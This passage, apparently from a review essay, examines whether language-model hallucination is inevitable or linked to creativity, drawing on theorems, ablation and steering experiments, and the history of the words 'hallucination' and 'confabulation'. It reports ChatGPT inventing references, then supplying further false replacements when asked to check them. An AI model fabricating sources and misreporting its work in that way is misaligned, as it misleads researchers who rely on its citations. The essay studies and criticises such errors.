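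A program can easily avoid error or achieve full variety if it doesn't have to do both. It avoids error if it only ever writes "I am a language model", and it achieves full variety if it can write any possible string.

The number game shows why the goals conflict. Suppose a program achieves both, and it sees 0, 1, 2 and so on. If this continued forever, the language would be the numbers from 0 upwards, so at some point the program must be able to say all the unseen ones and nothing below 0. At that point, it sees −1, and the numbers then continue upwards. By the same reasoning, it must eventually be able to say all the unseen numbers from −1 upwards and nothing lower. It then sees −2, and the game continues in this way. Over the infinite game, the program sees every whole number, so the language is all of them. But it keeps returning to a state in which it can't say anything below the lowest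 number it has seen, so it never achieves lasting breadth.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a program can't have both consistency and breadth for any list whose languages it could not identify. The theorem covers every program that writes one token at a time, including a language model that uses other software. If a program's range of possible outputs eventually stops changing, it can't have both even if it is allowed to leave out a finite number of valid strings.

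According to Kalavasis and colleagues, *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) extended the result by finding a list for which no program of any kind can achieve both goals. Kleinberg and Wei (2025) showed that a program can eventually avoid all invalid output and still cover a substantial part of the language. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) changes the rules by limiting what the program can remember.

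The conflict disappears if the program also sees examples labelled as invalid. In the number game, learning that −1 is invalid rules out the set of all whole numbers, so the program only has to find the starting point. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a program given both kinds of example can achieve consistency and breadth together for any countable collection of candidate sets. They take this as support for training models on human feedback, which gives a model examples of what not to write.

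### Proofs that every model makes mistakes

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion by a different method. They imagine numbering all the models in a collection and all the questions anyone could ask. They define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question, and a small change to the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

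The theorem by Xu and colleagues applies however developers build or train the models. But the "truth" in the proof is a set of answers chosen so that the models get some wrong, so the proof gives no reason to expect a mistake about the capital of Australia. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that the theorem does not apply to a model with outside sources of knowledge. Their definition of hallucination also allows only one correct output for each input, so the proof has no bearing on variety.

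A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in practice. For example, a model that failed only on questions more than a billion words long would fail on infinitely many, but people don't ask questions that long. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that with enough good training data and a suitable method, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes. They leave the effect on the diversity of outputs to future work.

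### From coverage to usefulness

In these theorems, breadth means covering the valid statements, and a program gets no credit for an invalid one. If a model can't cover all the true statements about Norwich shopkeepers without also writing some false ones, that may be a reason to tolerate the false ones, but readers would still be better off without them. The proofs therefore fit Puddifoot and Bortolotti's modest argument, that a useful process can justify tolerating its errors, much better than the claim that the errors are useful.

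The theorems alone don't support even the modest argument. Full breadth is an extreme goal, and there could be infinitely many valid sentences that a model can't write but that no user would miss. The cautious program in the number game never runs out of new outputs. Experiments, not the theorems, are needed to measure how much variety a real model loses when its developers halve its error rate.

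Fiction fits the mathematics least well. In factual writing, the valid outputs are the true statements, but a bedtime story can't be judged this way because its author isn't asserting anything. The valid outputs could instead be defined as all the stories that would satisfy the request. An invented detail such as the dragon's nine hundred clocks would then be valid, while a chapter in which Orla flies, contradicting the studio's fact sheet, would be invalid. Under this definition, the theorem might imply that a model able to write every acceptable story will also write some unacceptable ones.

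A conflict between good stories and bad stories would not support the defenders of confabulation, who need a conflict between good stories and true answers. Telling stories and answering factual questions are different tasks with different sets of valid outputs. A model could in principle say "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday and still invent a birthday for a dragon in a story.

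## Experiments on whether creativity and hallucination go together

Experiments are needed to show whether real models can keep storytelling and factual answers apart. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that they can't, because creativity and factuality are "fundamentally at odds" and a gain in one necessarily reduces the other. Other researchers have concluded the opposite, and one group calls imagination the antidote to hallucination.

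Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up two comparisons. Some researchers change a single model, for example by making its choice of words more random, and see whether its creativity and its errors rise together. Others compare many models and see whether the more creative ones make more errors. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. For example, added randomness could make every model both more creative and more prone to error, even if the more creative models make fewer errors than the others at the same level of randomness.

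### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to make a model's output more varied is to raise its temperature. If a model gives a word probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T it picks that word with probability proportional to p^(1/T).

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and, at a temperature of 1, gives Canberra a probability of 70%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 91%, 7% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they become 52%, 28% and 20%. The higher setting would suit someone who wanted a different city in each story, but it raises the error rate on the factual question from 30% to 48%. Lowering the temperature only helps if the most likely answer is right. If the model gave Sydney 70% instead, it would answer incorrectly more often at a low temperature.

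He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, tested four of Meta's Llama models on trivia questions with at least three accepted answers. Each model answered every question 50 times. They measured hallucination as the share of wrong answers and creativity as the number of different correct ones. When they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, both went up.

He and colleagues acknowledge that this is a narrow definition of creativity. The accepted answers to a trivia question are often different names for the same thing. The program also treated two correct answers as different if their embeddings were far enough apart, so "Nellie Melba" and a sentence about the Australian soprano Dame Nellie Melba might count as two creative answers. Because only correct answers count, the experiment can't show that the errors have any value.

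Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, used more open-ended tasks. They gave six models 100 problems from ten scientific fields, collected ten short proposals for each problem, and had language models score the proposals from 1 to 5. They called a proposal an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. A "defective hallucination" had factual errors, faulty logic or serious violations of scientific principles, and no innovation or practical use.

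The definition of an intelligent hallucination doesn't require anything in the proposal to be false or unsupported, so the term just means a good idea. The table gives the results for the five models whose temperature the researchers could change.

| Model | Good ideas at 0.4 | Good ideas at 1.0 | Defective proposals at 0.4 | Defective proposals at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.4% | 13.4% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
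| GPT-4o | 7.1% | 9.6% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.6% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.7% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.2% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Each model wrote 1,000 proposals at each setting, so a change of half a percentage point is only five proposals and could be luck. But all ten changes went in the same direction, which is good evidence that temperature affects both.

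Developers can easily manage this kind of trade-off by setting a low temperature for factual questions and a high one for stories. Some methods also try to improve both factual accuracy and creativity at a single setting. *REAL Sampling* (2024) adjusts the cut-off below which a program ignores improbable words. Human raters found its text more factual than text from a standard cut-off method, although they agreed with each other only modestly (a correlation of 0.37).

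### Methods for reducing hallucination

If creativity depends on hallucination, methods that reduce hallucination should make models less creative. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected this and tested three such methods.

- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them, and revise.
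- DoLa compares the next-word predictions from a model's late layers with those from an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability rises between the two.
- Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt.

The experiments measured divergent creativity, the production of many different or unusual ideas, on two kinds of task. The first was NeoCoder, a set of 199 programming problems that bans more and more of the usual techniques. The score is the share of techniques in the model's program that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. The second was CS4, in which a model revises a story to meet up to 39 constraints. A story scores higher the less it repeats sequences of two, three or four words.

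| Method | Change in score on programming problems | Change in score on stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B; +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B; −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% for Llama 1B and 8B; about +2% for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | −2.5% to −0.5%, apart from a single +3% for Mistral 7B | Down to −8% for Llama 1B; −3% to −2% for Llama 8B and Mistral 7B |
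| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, depending on the model | Not tested |

These are relative changes, so even the 12.5% gain would only raise a score from 0.24 to 0.27. Convergent creativity, which requires a correct solution that respects the constraints, hardly changed with any method.

Banerjee and colleagues did not measure hallucination in these runs, which is a large gap in the experiment. They relied on earlier research showing that each method reduces hallucination, mostly on factual questions, so we don't know how many errors Chain of Verification removed from these models, or whether retrieval removed any. The retrieved documents were mostly tutorials and technical references, a poor match for programming problems written as short stories.

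The creativity scores are crude too. An unusual technique earns credit even if the program doesn't work, and a story made of random words would score well because it would rarely repeat a phrase. Still, Chain of Verification usually raised these scores, which suggests that reducing hallucination doesn't always make output less varied. The extra rounds of questioning and revision may have led the models to consider more options, but the researchers did not test this.

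The prompts Yang and colleagues compared also had mixed effects. Adding background documents made both good ideas and defective proposals rarer in all six models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made defective proposals rarer in all six, but good ideas became more common in one model, stayed level in another and became rarer in four. A looser prompt that encouraged innovation gave the best results, with more good ideas and fewer defective proposals in every model. In GPT-4o, for example, good ideas rose from 9.6% to 18.6% and defective proposals fell from 1.3% to 0.5%.

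Yang and colleagues describe the relationship as nonlinear, by which they seem to mean that the two rates don't simply rise and fall together. The result for the looser prompt partly follows from the definitions, because a proposal can't be both intelligent and defective, and a flawed proposal that the judges find innovative no longer fits the description of a defective one. Average feasibility also fell slightly in all six models under the looser prompt, which these categories don't show.

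### Disabling parts of a model

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that creativity and hallucination are connected inside a model. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, they intervened in the computations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small models from 2024.

A language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token as it processes text, and every layer adds to those numbers. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and others come from MLPs, which process each token separately. Ablating one of these components means disabling it to see what changes. Glazer and colleagues replaced a component's additions with their average over many texts, so that it still contributed typical values but no longer responded to the text being processed.

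1. They ablated each attention head and each quarter of an MLP in turn, and measured how much less creative the model's stories became.
2. They ranked the components by this loss on two sets of story tasks, combined the rankings and kept the top ten for each model.
3. They ablated each of the ten while the model answered factual questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.
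4. For comparison, they ablated 200 randomly chosen components.

Disabling several of the creativity components improved the models' accuracy more than disabling almost any randomly chosen component did. Disabling one attention head in Llama changed its answer about which planet has the largest volcano in the solar system from Venus to Mars, which is correct. Disabling any of three components in Qwen corrected its answer about which country hosted the 2006 football World Cup from Italy to Germany.

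Glazer and colleagues report results only for creativity components that beat the random ones, so the average effect of all ten is unknown. Their examples of corrected answers come from four components in Llama and five in Qwen. If those are the ones that beat the random components, the result is still impressive, since only about one in twenty random components would land in the top 5% of random results.

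However, the random components may be too weak a comparison. Most parts of a model probably have little effect on any given task, whereas the researchers chose the creativity components because they had a large effect. Disabling influential components could produce both large gains and large losses in accuracy, and reporting only the gains would make them look like a pattern. A better control would be components that have an equally large effect on something unrelated to creativity, such as keeping a story in the past tense.

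The accuracy score also counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches an accepted one. When asked in which decade Parliament created the New Model Army, Qwen originally answered "1645", which is the right year but was marked wrong. After ablation it answered "1640s", which was marked correct. In another case, "clothing" became "skirt". Most of the published examples are real corrections, but some of the improvement came from answering in the expected form. The prompt also required a word or phrase, so the experiment can't show whether ablation would make a model more likely to say that it doesn't know.

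### Steering towards creativity

Glazer and colleagues also used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state while it writes. To find a direction for creativity, they gave each model 50 sets of three words and two prompts for each set. The creative prompt asked for an unconventional story and ruled out the obvious one. For "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", the story could not be about filling up a vehicle. The standard prompt asked for a straightforward story. The average internal state during the creative stories minus the average during the standard ones gave a direction v, and the researchers then changed the state h to

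h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes the model towards its state when writing creative stories, and a negative α pushes it away.

| α | Llama: correct trivia answers | Llama: surprise | Qwen: correct trivia answers | Qwen: surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
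| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

"Surprise" is the creativity score in this experiment, and it measures how far apart in meaning each sentence of a story is from the one before. Earlier research found that it agrees well with expert judgements, but it would reward a story that changed the subject in every sentence over an original story about a single quiet afternoon. (For the ablations, the researchers also had GPT-4 judge a second set of stories.)

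Overall, the results show a trade-off between accuracy and surprise. Accuracy rose at negative α, which suggests that steering does more than disrupt the model, since disruption alone should lower accuracy in both directions. But the change in surprise for each point of accuracy varies a lot. In Qwen, setting α to −1 raised accuracy by 4.5 points and reduced surprise by 9%, while setting it to +1 lowered accuracy by 7.5 points without increasing surprise.

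The researchers built a second direction, for hallucination, by comparing each model's state when it answered trivia questions wrongly with its state when it answered correctly. The cosine similarity between the creativity and hallucination directions was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, where 0 would mean they were perpendicular. As a control, the researchers used a direction for positive or negative sentiment in film reviews. Its similarity to the other two was close to zero in Llama but −0.46 and −0.39 in Qwen, so supposedly unrelated directions in Qwen can overlap quite a lot. But sentiment doesn't explain the main result, because removing the sentiment component from both of Qwen's directions would still leave a similarity of about 0.69.

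The directions also affected scores on tests that involve no storytelling. In one test, the model lists unusual uses of common objects, and in the other, it lists words as unrelated to each other as possible. Steering away from creativity lowered both models' scores on both tests. Steering towards factuality also lowered them, but only Qwen's score for unrelated words fell much, from 68.1 to 60.7.

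It is less clear what the two directions have in common. The creative prompt forbids the obvious story, so v may represent a general tendency to avoid the obvious. That tendency would help a model list unrelated words but hurt it at trivia, where the obvious answer is often right. The hallucination direction could reflect something similar, since models tend to answer wrongly when a question is obscure and no answer stands out. In that case, the experiment has found a control for how predictable a model's output is, similar to temperature but acting inside the model. Glazer and colleagues could reply that avoiding the predictable is a large part of creativity, and that this is the connection they meant.

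Glazer and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is structural and that reducing hallucination through these components will also reduce creativity somewhat. This follows if a developer makes the change permanent, but steering and ablation can be switched on and off. A chatbot could run Qwen with α at −2 for trivia questions and at 0 for stories, which would give it 50.0% on trivia without making its stories less creative. They also suggest designs that separate creative and factual modes. Recognising which mode a request needs would be difficult, and some requests need both.

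### Comparing 79 models

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* They tested the idea, which they associate with Sui and colleagues' work on narrativity, that imagination and hallucination come from the same tendency. Their test, called Whiteboard, gave the same 80 tasks to 79 models from 18 companies, and they scored each response for both imagination and hallucination.

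Each Whiteboard task specifies what the model may invent. In one story task, according to the fact sheet, Priya can tell left from right by touch and the marble floor has raised cracks. One model had Priya feel her way along the cracks and use them as a map to the exit. Whiteboard gave this the top score for imagination and counted no hallucinations. In another task, Otto can identify coins by their weight and has to return a lost pouch. A model wrote that the weight of the coins showed they came from Sima's spice stall, and that Sima knew the owner. Whiteboard counted both details as hallucinations because the fact sheet didn't support them.

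Many people who asked for a story would be happy for Sima to know the owner. Whiteboard's hallucinations therefore include inventions that an ordinary request for fiction would allow.

The researchers divided imagination into seven types and hallucination into ten. They left one type of hallucination out of this analysis and calculated the correlation across models for each of the 63 remaining pairs of imagination and hallucination types. They used three versions of the scores, for 189 correlations in all. After strict statistical corrections, 23 remained significant, and 22 of those were negative. Within each of the 55 tasks with enough variation to analyse, models that scored higher for imagination tended to score lower for hallucination, with a median correlation of −0.63.

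This result is partly due to the scoring. In the "gated" version, Whiteboard multiplies a response's raw imagination score by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the response keeps to what the task allows. A raw score of 0.8 stays at 0.8 if the gate is 1, but falls to 0.2 if the gate is 0.25. Responses with a lot of unsupported content tend to have low gates, so their imagination scores tend to be reduced more.

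The "residual" version is worse in this respect. It subtracts a multiple of the hallucination score from the imagination score, supposedly to remove any mechanical link between them. But if two scores are unrelated and equally spread out, subtracting half the second from the first creates a correlation of −0.45 between the result and the second score. The strongest correlation Tang and colleagues report, −0.81 between making good analogies and transferring facts falsely from one subject to another, comes from this version. The correlation for the same pair is −0.72 in the gated version, and the pair doesn't appear among the robust results for the raw scores.

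Only six of the 23 correlations use the raw scores. All six are negative, ranging from −0.51 to −0.60, so the gate and the subtraction can't be the whole explanation. The same pair can appear in all three versions, so the 23 correlations cover ten different pairs, nine of them negative.

Even with the raw scores, the definitions make a negative correlation likely, though they don't guarantee it. Whiteboard defines imaginative storytelling as a new and coherent story grounded in the fact sheet, and the matching hallucination as detail that the sheet doesn't support. Tang and colleagues say that each such pair is "a single operation read from two sides". However, they calculated the two scores from different signals, and a response can score highly on both. One model described a world where footsteps glow for a minute, then added security systems that detect the glow, and got top marks for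 both imagination and violating the task's logic.

General ability could also produce the correlation, because a better model follows instructions more carefully and has better ideas. When Tang and colleagues controlled for ability, the overall correlation shrank from about −0.41 to −0.09. This control may remove too much, because it used imagination scores on other tasks for models without an outside rating. The 22 negative correlations between specific types also remained after this control. The 55 tasks don't rule out ability as an explanation, because the same 79 models did all of them and a generally better model will tend to do better on each.

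Two people also rated 6,640 responses without seeing Whiteboard's scores. Their ratings agreed fairly well with those scores for both imagination and hallucination. But in the human ratings, the correlation between the two traits was −0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to +0.11, which is compatible with a moderate negative relationship, no relationship or a slight positive one. Tang and colleagues accept that human ratings have not confirmed the strength of their main result.

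The raters also judged whether the task permitted each piece of unsupported content. They accepted between 18.7% and 22.8% of it, depending on the type, and the differences between types could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that one kind of hallucination is the productive one. It also fits the view that permission depends on the request, because raters accepted invented details about as often as invented citations.

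These results are far from showing that imagination is the antidote to hallucination. Tang and colleagues did not try to make any model more imaginative, so they did not test whether doing so would make it hallucinate less.

### How both results can be true

Tang and colleagues describe their finding as a pattern within models, but every correlation they report is across different models. Glazer and colleagues changed individual models. The two results could both be correct, as this made-up example shows.

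| Model | Setting | Creativity score | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Cautious | 20 | 40% |
| Weak | Free | 30 | 50% |
| Middling | Cautious | 40 | 25% |
| Middling | Free | 50 | 35% |
| Strong | Cautious | 60 | 10% |
| Strong | Free | 70 | 20% |

Switching any of the models from cautious to free adds 10 points of creativity and 10 percentage points of error. Yet at either setting, the more creative models make fewer errors. Comparing the models at one setting would therefore show a perfect negative correlation between creativity and error, while changing the setting on a single model would show a trade-off. Moving from the weak model's cautious setting to the strong model's free one increases creativity and reduces error, so a user can avoid the trade-off by changing models.

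In Yang and colleagues' temperature results, good ideas and defective proposals rose together within each of the five models. Between models, those that produced more good ideas tended to produce fewer defective proposals, with a rank correlation of −0.6 at both temperatures. Five models are too few to establish this negative correlation, but it agrees with Whiteboard.

The models in *Shakespearean Sparks* don't fit this pattern as well. The larger ones were more creative but also hallucinated more. The paper tested only four models, from three generations of Llama, so differences in training could easily be confused with differences in size. Its creativity score also rewards varied wording, while Whiteboard rewards following the rules of a task.

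A trade-off within a model may also be less strict than it looks, because the model may be able to improve on one measure without losing on the other. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 5, among similar requests. They measured quality as the probability of a permitted answer, and diversity as the entropy over the permitted answers. A model that always says 3 has perfect quality but no diversity, while one that gives each of the six numbers equally often has perfect quality and maximum diversity, so this task doesn't require a trade-off.

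The training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot tends to narrow its answers, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some of a chatbot's layers with the versions from before that training. As they restored more layers, diversity gradually rose and quality gradually fell. But for each of the three original chatbots, some mixture of old and new layers gave more diversity with at least the same quality. The chosen mixtures also made poems, stories and jokes more varied while keeping quality high.

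Glazer and colleagues studied two of the same three models. In Llama, restoring layers 12 to 17 worked best, and the creativity components they describe are in layers 11 to 16. This overlap may be a coincidence, and quality in the number task means following an instruction rather than getting facts right. It would be worth checking how restoring those layers affects trivia answers.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

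At least three explanations could account for most of these findings. Invention and error may depend on the same mechanism, so that developers can't suppress one without weakening the other. Models may instead have a general tendency to depart from the obvious, which they could learn to use only when a request calls for it. Or differences in ability may explain the pattern between models, with little connection between invention and error within any one model.

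To tell these apart, researchers could make several copies of one model and train them to different levels of factual accuracy, including when to say "I don't know". Another copy would get the same amount of training on something unrelated, because any extra training might narrow a model's output. All the copies would then answer factual questions and write stories. People who didn't know which copy wrote which story would rate the stories for originality and quality, regardless of truth. Repeating this with weak and strong models would give separate estimates of how creativity and hallucination are related within a single model and across different models.

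| Explanation | What should happen to the stories as accuracy improves |
|---|---|
| Shared machinery | They get worse in every model, even if the training also includes good stories |
| A habit of avoiding the obvious | They get worse if the training covers only factual questions, but recover once it includes stories too |
| Differences in ability | They stay about the same within each model, though stronger models do better at both tasks |

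The experiment should also include tasks that need invention and accuracy in the same text. For example, a historical novel about Ann Tolley needs made-up conversations and the right date for the railway. Changing the temperature or the steering between requests wouldn't help, because the novelist wants both in one paragraph. If accurate models wrote duller dialogue for Tolley even after training on plenty of good historical fiction, that would strongly support the claim by defenders of confabulation that models can't invent well without making some errors.

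Researchers could run a less demanding version now. They could steer Llama and Qwen while the models write stories from Whiteboard's fact sheets, then have people rate the stories and count the contradictions. If steering towards creativity improved the stories only when it also added contradictions, the connection would extend beyond trivia to fiction, where it matters most.

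## Whether the word should be neutral or negative

An experiment like that could show whether invention and error occur together, but researchers would still disagree about what to call the results. People who defend confabulation seem to be praising mistakes if the word means an error, while people who object to it seem to be objecting even to fiction if the word just means invention.

Past usage doesn't settle whether the word should be neutral or negative. Computer scientists have used both "confabulation" and "hallucination" approvingly, but one computer scientist complained about a program's hallucinations as early as 1982.

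### Fingerprints, faces and news stories

In the mid-1980s, Eric Mjolsness wrote a doctoral thesis about cleaning up fingerprint images so that computers could match them. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, describes its two stages. The first was to obtain a neural network that turned random input into clean patterns resembling fingerprints, a process Mjolsness called hallucination. The second was to modify the network so that a real fingerprint would yield a clean pattern close to the original.

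Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used the word similarly in 1999 for a program that enlarged small pictures of faces. A small picture lacks fine detail, so the program added pixels that would suit a face, and Baker and Kanade called these pixels hallucinated. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), image researchers chose the word specifically for outputs that were literally false but sometimes useful.

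A hallucination can mislead even when the word is used in this approving sense. Suppose a detective uses a program to enlarge a blurred face from a security camera, and the program adds an eyebrow that is typical of faces in general but doesn't match the suspect's. The program has worked as intended, but the detective would be wrong to treat the eyebrow as evidence.

In text processing, "hallucination" seems to have started as a complaint. FRUMP was an early program that skimmed news stories for a fixed set of events. In 1982, John Tait pointed out that it sometimes detected one of these events in a text about something else, and called this "the hallucination of matches". He thought the system should probably give no analysis and indicate that it couldn't process the text. Kalai and colleagues make much the same case for "I don't know" today.

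The two traditions differ in what the word covers as well as in tone. Tait used "hallucinations" for failures, whereas the image researchers used the word for a process and everything it produced, including details that happened to be right.

### Confabulation as a method

In the 1990s, the physicist Stephen Thaler patented the Creativity Machine, a system that used two neural networks to generate and evaluate ideas. He trained the first network on existing examples and then added noise to its internal connections so that it produced patterns that were not in those examples. The second network selected the promising ones. Thaler called all the new patterns confabulations, whether or not they were good.

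FunSearch also pairs a generator with an evaluator, but its developers call only the bad candidates confabulations, whereas Thaler uses the word for all of them.

The engineer Robert Hecht-Nielsen went further in the 2000s and proposed that confabulation is the basic operation of all thought. In his theory, the mind picks the conclusion c that makes the known facts F most probable. It maximises P(F | c), which he called cogency, rather than P(c | F), the probability of the conclusion given the facts.

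For example, suppose a program must finish the sentence "The shopkeeper balanced her". In its training text, "books" appears 1,000 times, 20 of them after that phrase, and "ledger" appears 50 times, 5 of them after it. An ordinary language model would favour "books", because it is four times as likely to come next. Hecht-Nielsen's rule picks "ledger", because the phrase precedes 10% of its appearances but only 2% of those of "books".

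On this theory, someone who correctly concludes that it is raining has confabulated. "Confabulation" can't be a criticism if it applies equally to everything people get right.

### How hallucination came to mean failure

Journalists often trace the current meaning of "hallucination" to a 2015 blog post by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, about networks that made up plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. They also point to a 2018 paper on machine translation by researchers working with Google. The researchers warned that even occasional hallucinations could make users lose trust in a translation system, or leave a user falsely confident in a very bad translation. According to Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”* (2023), language researchers began to see hallucination as pernicious in about 2017.

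The writer Naomi Klein has argued that AI companies settled on the word because it supports a myth about their machines. Pearson was suspicious of this explanation because it was so satisfying, and went back to the early papers, where the word was in use decades before anyone sold chatbots. Companies may have exploited the word, but they didn't invent it for that purpose.

Pearson still thinks the word "hallucination" flatters the product, because people who hallucinate usually see the world correctly the rest of the time. The metaphor therefore makes a false answer look like a lapse in a generally reliable view of reality. OpenAI seems to have had some doubts too. In a footnote to its GPT-4 report, it acknowledged that the term might suggest human qualities and give readers a wrong idea of how the model learns, but it kept using the term.

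Pearson would rather the public used "hallucination" as image processing does, for everything the program outputs. This would remind people that true and false answers come from the same process. However, they would then need another word for the false answers, and the most obvious candidate already has that meaning.

### The clinicians' case for confabulation

By 2023, several writers wanted to replace "hallucination" with "confabulation". Benj Edwards argued in the technology magazine Ars Technica that confabulation was a better metaphor, though also imperfect, because "there's a creative gap-filling principle at work". Schnider's research casts doubt on whether gap-filling explains what patients do, so Edwards's comparison may suit the popular idea of confabulation better than the clinical condition.

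Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, hoped that a more precise metaphor would improve public understanding and might suggest new directions for research. They define confabulation as producing incorrect narrative details, influenced by existing knowledge, experience, expectations and context, without recognising that the details are incorrect. Under that definition, an invented detail in a novel isn't a confabulation, because the novelist knows it is invented.

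The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told MIT Technology Review in May 2023 that he preferred "confabulation" because it is the correct term in psychology. He added that people confabulate all the time and that language models resemble us in this respect. The comparison makes the behaviour seem less strange, but it doesn't make it harmless. The shoppers who praised the softness of their stockings were behaving normally, but they were still wrong about why they chose them.

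The question of stigma came up in an exchange of letters in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Teva Brender, a physician, had used "hallucination" in an article about AI in medical practice. Rami Hatem, the psychiatrist Joseph Thornton and a colleague objected in a letter. According to AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?*, Thornton thought "confabulation" was closer to clinical usage and would avoid further stigmatising both AI and people who experience hallucinations. Sui and colleagues describe the exchange as a trade-off between the stigma attached to "hallucination" and the human qualities that "confabulation" may suggest.

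The argument about accuracy is fairly good, since saying that a model confabulates at least doesn't imply that it sees or hears anything. But *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that people and models are alike mainly in their behaviour, since both fill gaps and produce coherent accounts. The mechanisms differ, because a language model has no memories of a life it has lived.

The argument about stigma is weaker. Hallucinations occur in schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease, and in many healthy people, such as the recently bereaved. Confabulation occurs in dementia and after brain damage. Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" therefore changes which patients chatbot errors are compared with. Patients who confabulate may mind less, perhaps because fewer people know the word, but only a survey of patients could show that.

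A more accurate word also needn't be a kinder one. Vannacci, for one, still treats confabulation as a fault.

### What Emsley wrote

Sui and colleagues think "confabulation" is more neutral. They say this makes it more considerate towards people with mental health disorders and better at showing that nobody meant any harm. They cite an editorial by Robin Emsley, the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, but it supports only part of the claim.

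Emsley (2023) asked ChatGPT for research on antipsychotic drugs and the thalamus, a region of the brain. ChatGPT gave five references. The first was a real study, but it didn't focus on the thalamus, and Emsley couldn't trace three of the other four. When Emsley asked it to check one of them, the program produced an apology and a replacement, which was also wrong, as was the next replacement. The editorial is titled *ChatGPT: these are not hallucinations – they’re fabrications and falsifications*.

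Emsley took the words "fabrication" and "falsification" from the US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in publicly funded health research. Fabrication means making up data or results, and falsification means altering or omitting them so that they misrepresent the research. The distinction is useful for describing chatbot errors. An invented reference is a fabrication, and a real study cited for the wrong findings is closer to a falsification.

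Emsley adds that if one assumes "the absence of malicious intent", confabulation would be a better description. This supports Sui and colleagues' point about intent, but Emsley never calls the word neutral or mentions stigma. Sui and colleagues also say that "confabulation" signals that an output is not a fabrication, but fabrication is one of the two words Emsley chose for the title.

In the editorial, Emsley objects to "hallucination" partly because it is too charitable, so the aim was not to soften the language. Emsley also asks why there has been no public outcry over "such a profoundly defective tool" and compares ChatGPT to a colleague with pseudologia fantastica, a psychiatric term for compulsive lying. Consideration for patients was therefore probably not the main concern. Thornton would have been a better source on stigma.

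### Keeping the word for faults

Most technical definitions of confabulation, and NIST's official one, describe it as something to prevent. Even Taveekitworachai and colleagues, whose null-shot prompt exploits a model's tendency to invent things, note that people generally regard confabulation as undesirable in humans and language models.

There is a practical reason to keep the word negative. A hospital comparing two chatbots wants to know how often each one gives patients false information. If "confabulation" also covered requested stories, a chatbot could have a higher confabulation rate just because more of its users asked for stories. The hospital would have to separate out the harmful cases before it could use the rates to compare the chatbots.

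A word that refers only to faults can still be too broad. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* criticizes "hallucination" for grouping together problems as different as missing source material, unclear prompts and manipulated training data. The remedy depends on the cause. A user can rewrite an unclear prompt, but only the developer can do much about the training data.

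Errors can be useful and still be errors. The Prospect columnist, who teaches at a university, put essay questions into ChatGPT and found invented citations that a specialist would notice. The columnist was glad of them because false citations gave examiners a way to spot essays that students hadn't written.

### Objections to all the psychological words

In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject the terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They start from George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor uses something familiar to explain something less familiar. For example, calling a tired person "a little rusty" uses what we know about machines to describe a mind. Pantsar and Fabry add three ways a metaphor can fail.

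- The two things may not be similar enough.
- There may be no sensible way to match the parts of one with the parts of the other.
- The supposedly familiar thing may itself be unclear.

Pantsar and Fabry think "hallucination" fails in three ways. Chatbots have no conscious perceptions, writing is an action and so doesn't match a disorder of perception, and specialists disagree about what hallucinations are. Researchers also disagree about "confabulation", applying it to memory, to language or to badly supported beliefs. Limiting it to memory doesn't help, since a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. Pantsar and Fabry also point to a growing consensus that people confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives, which a chatbot doesn't do.

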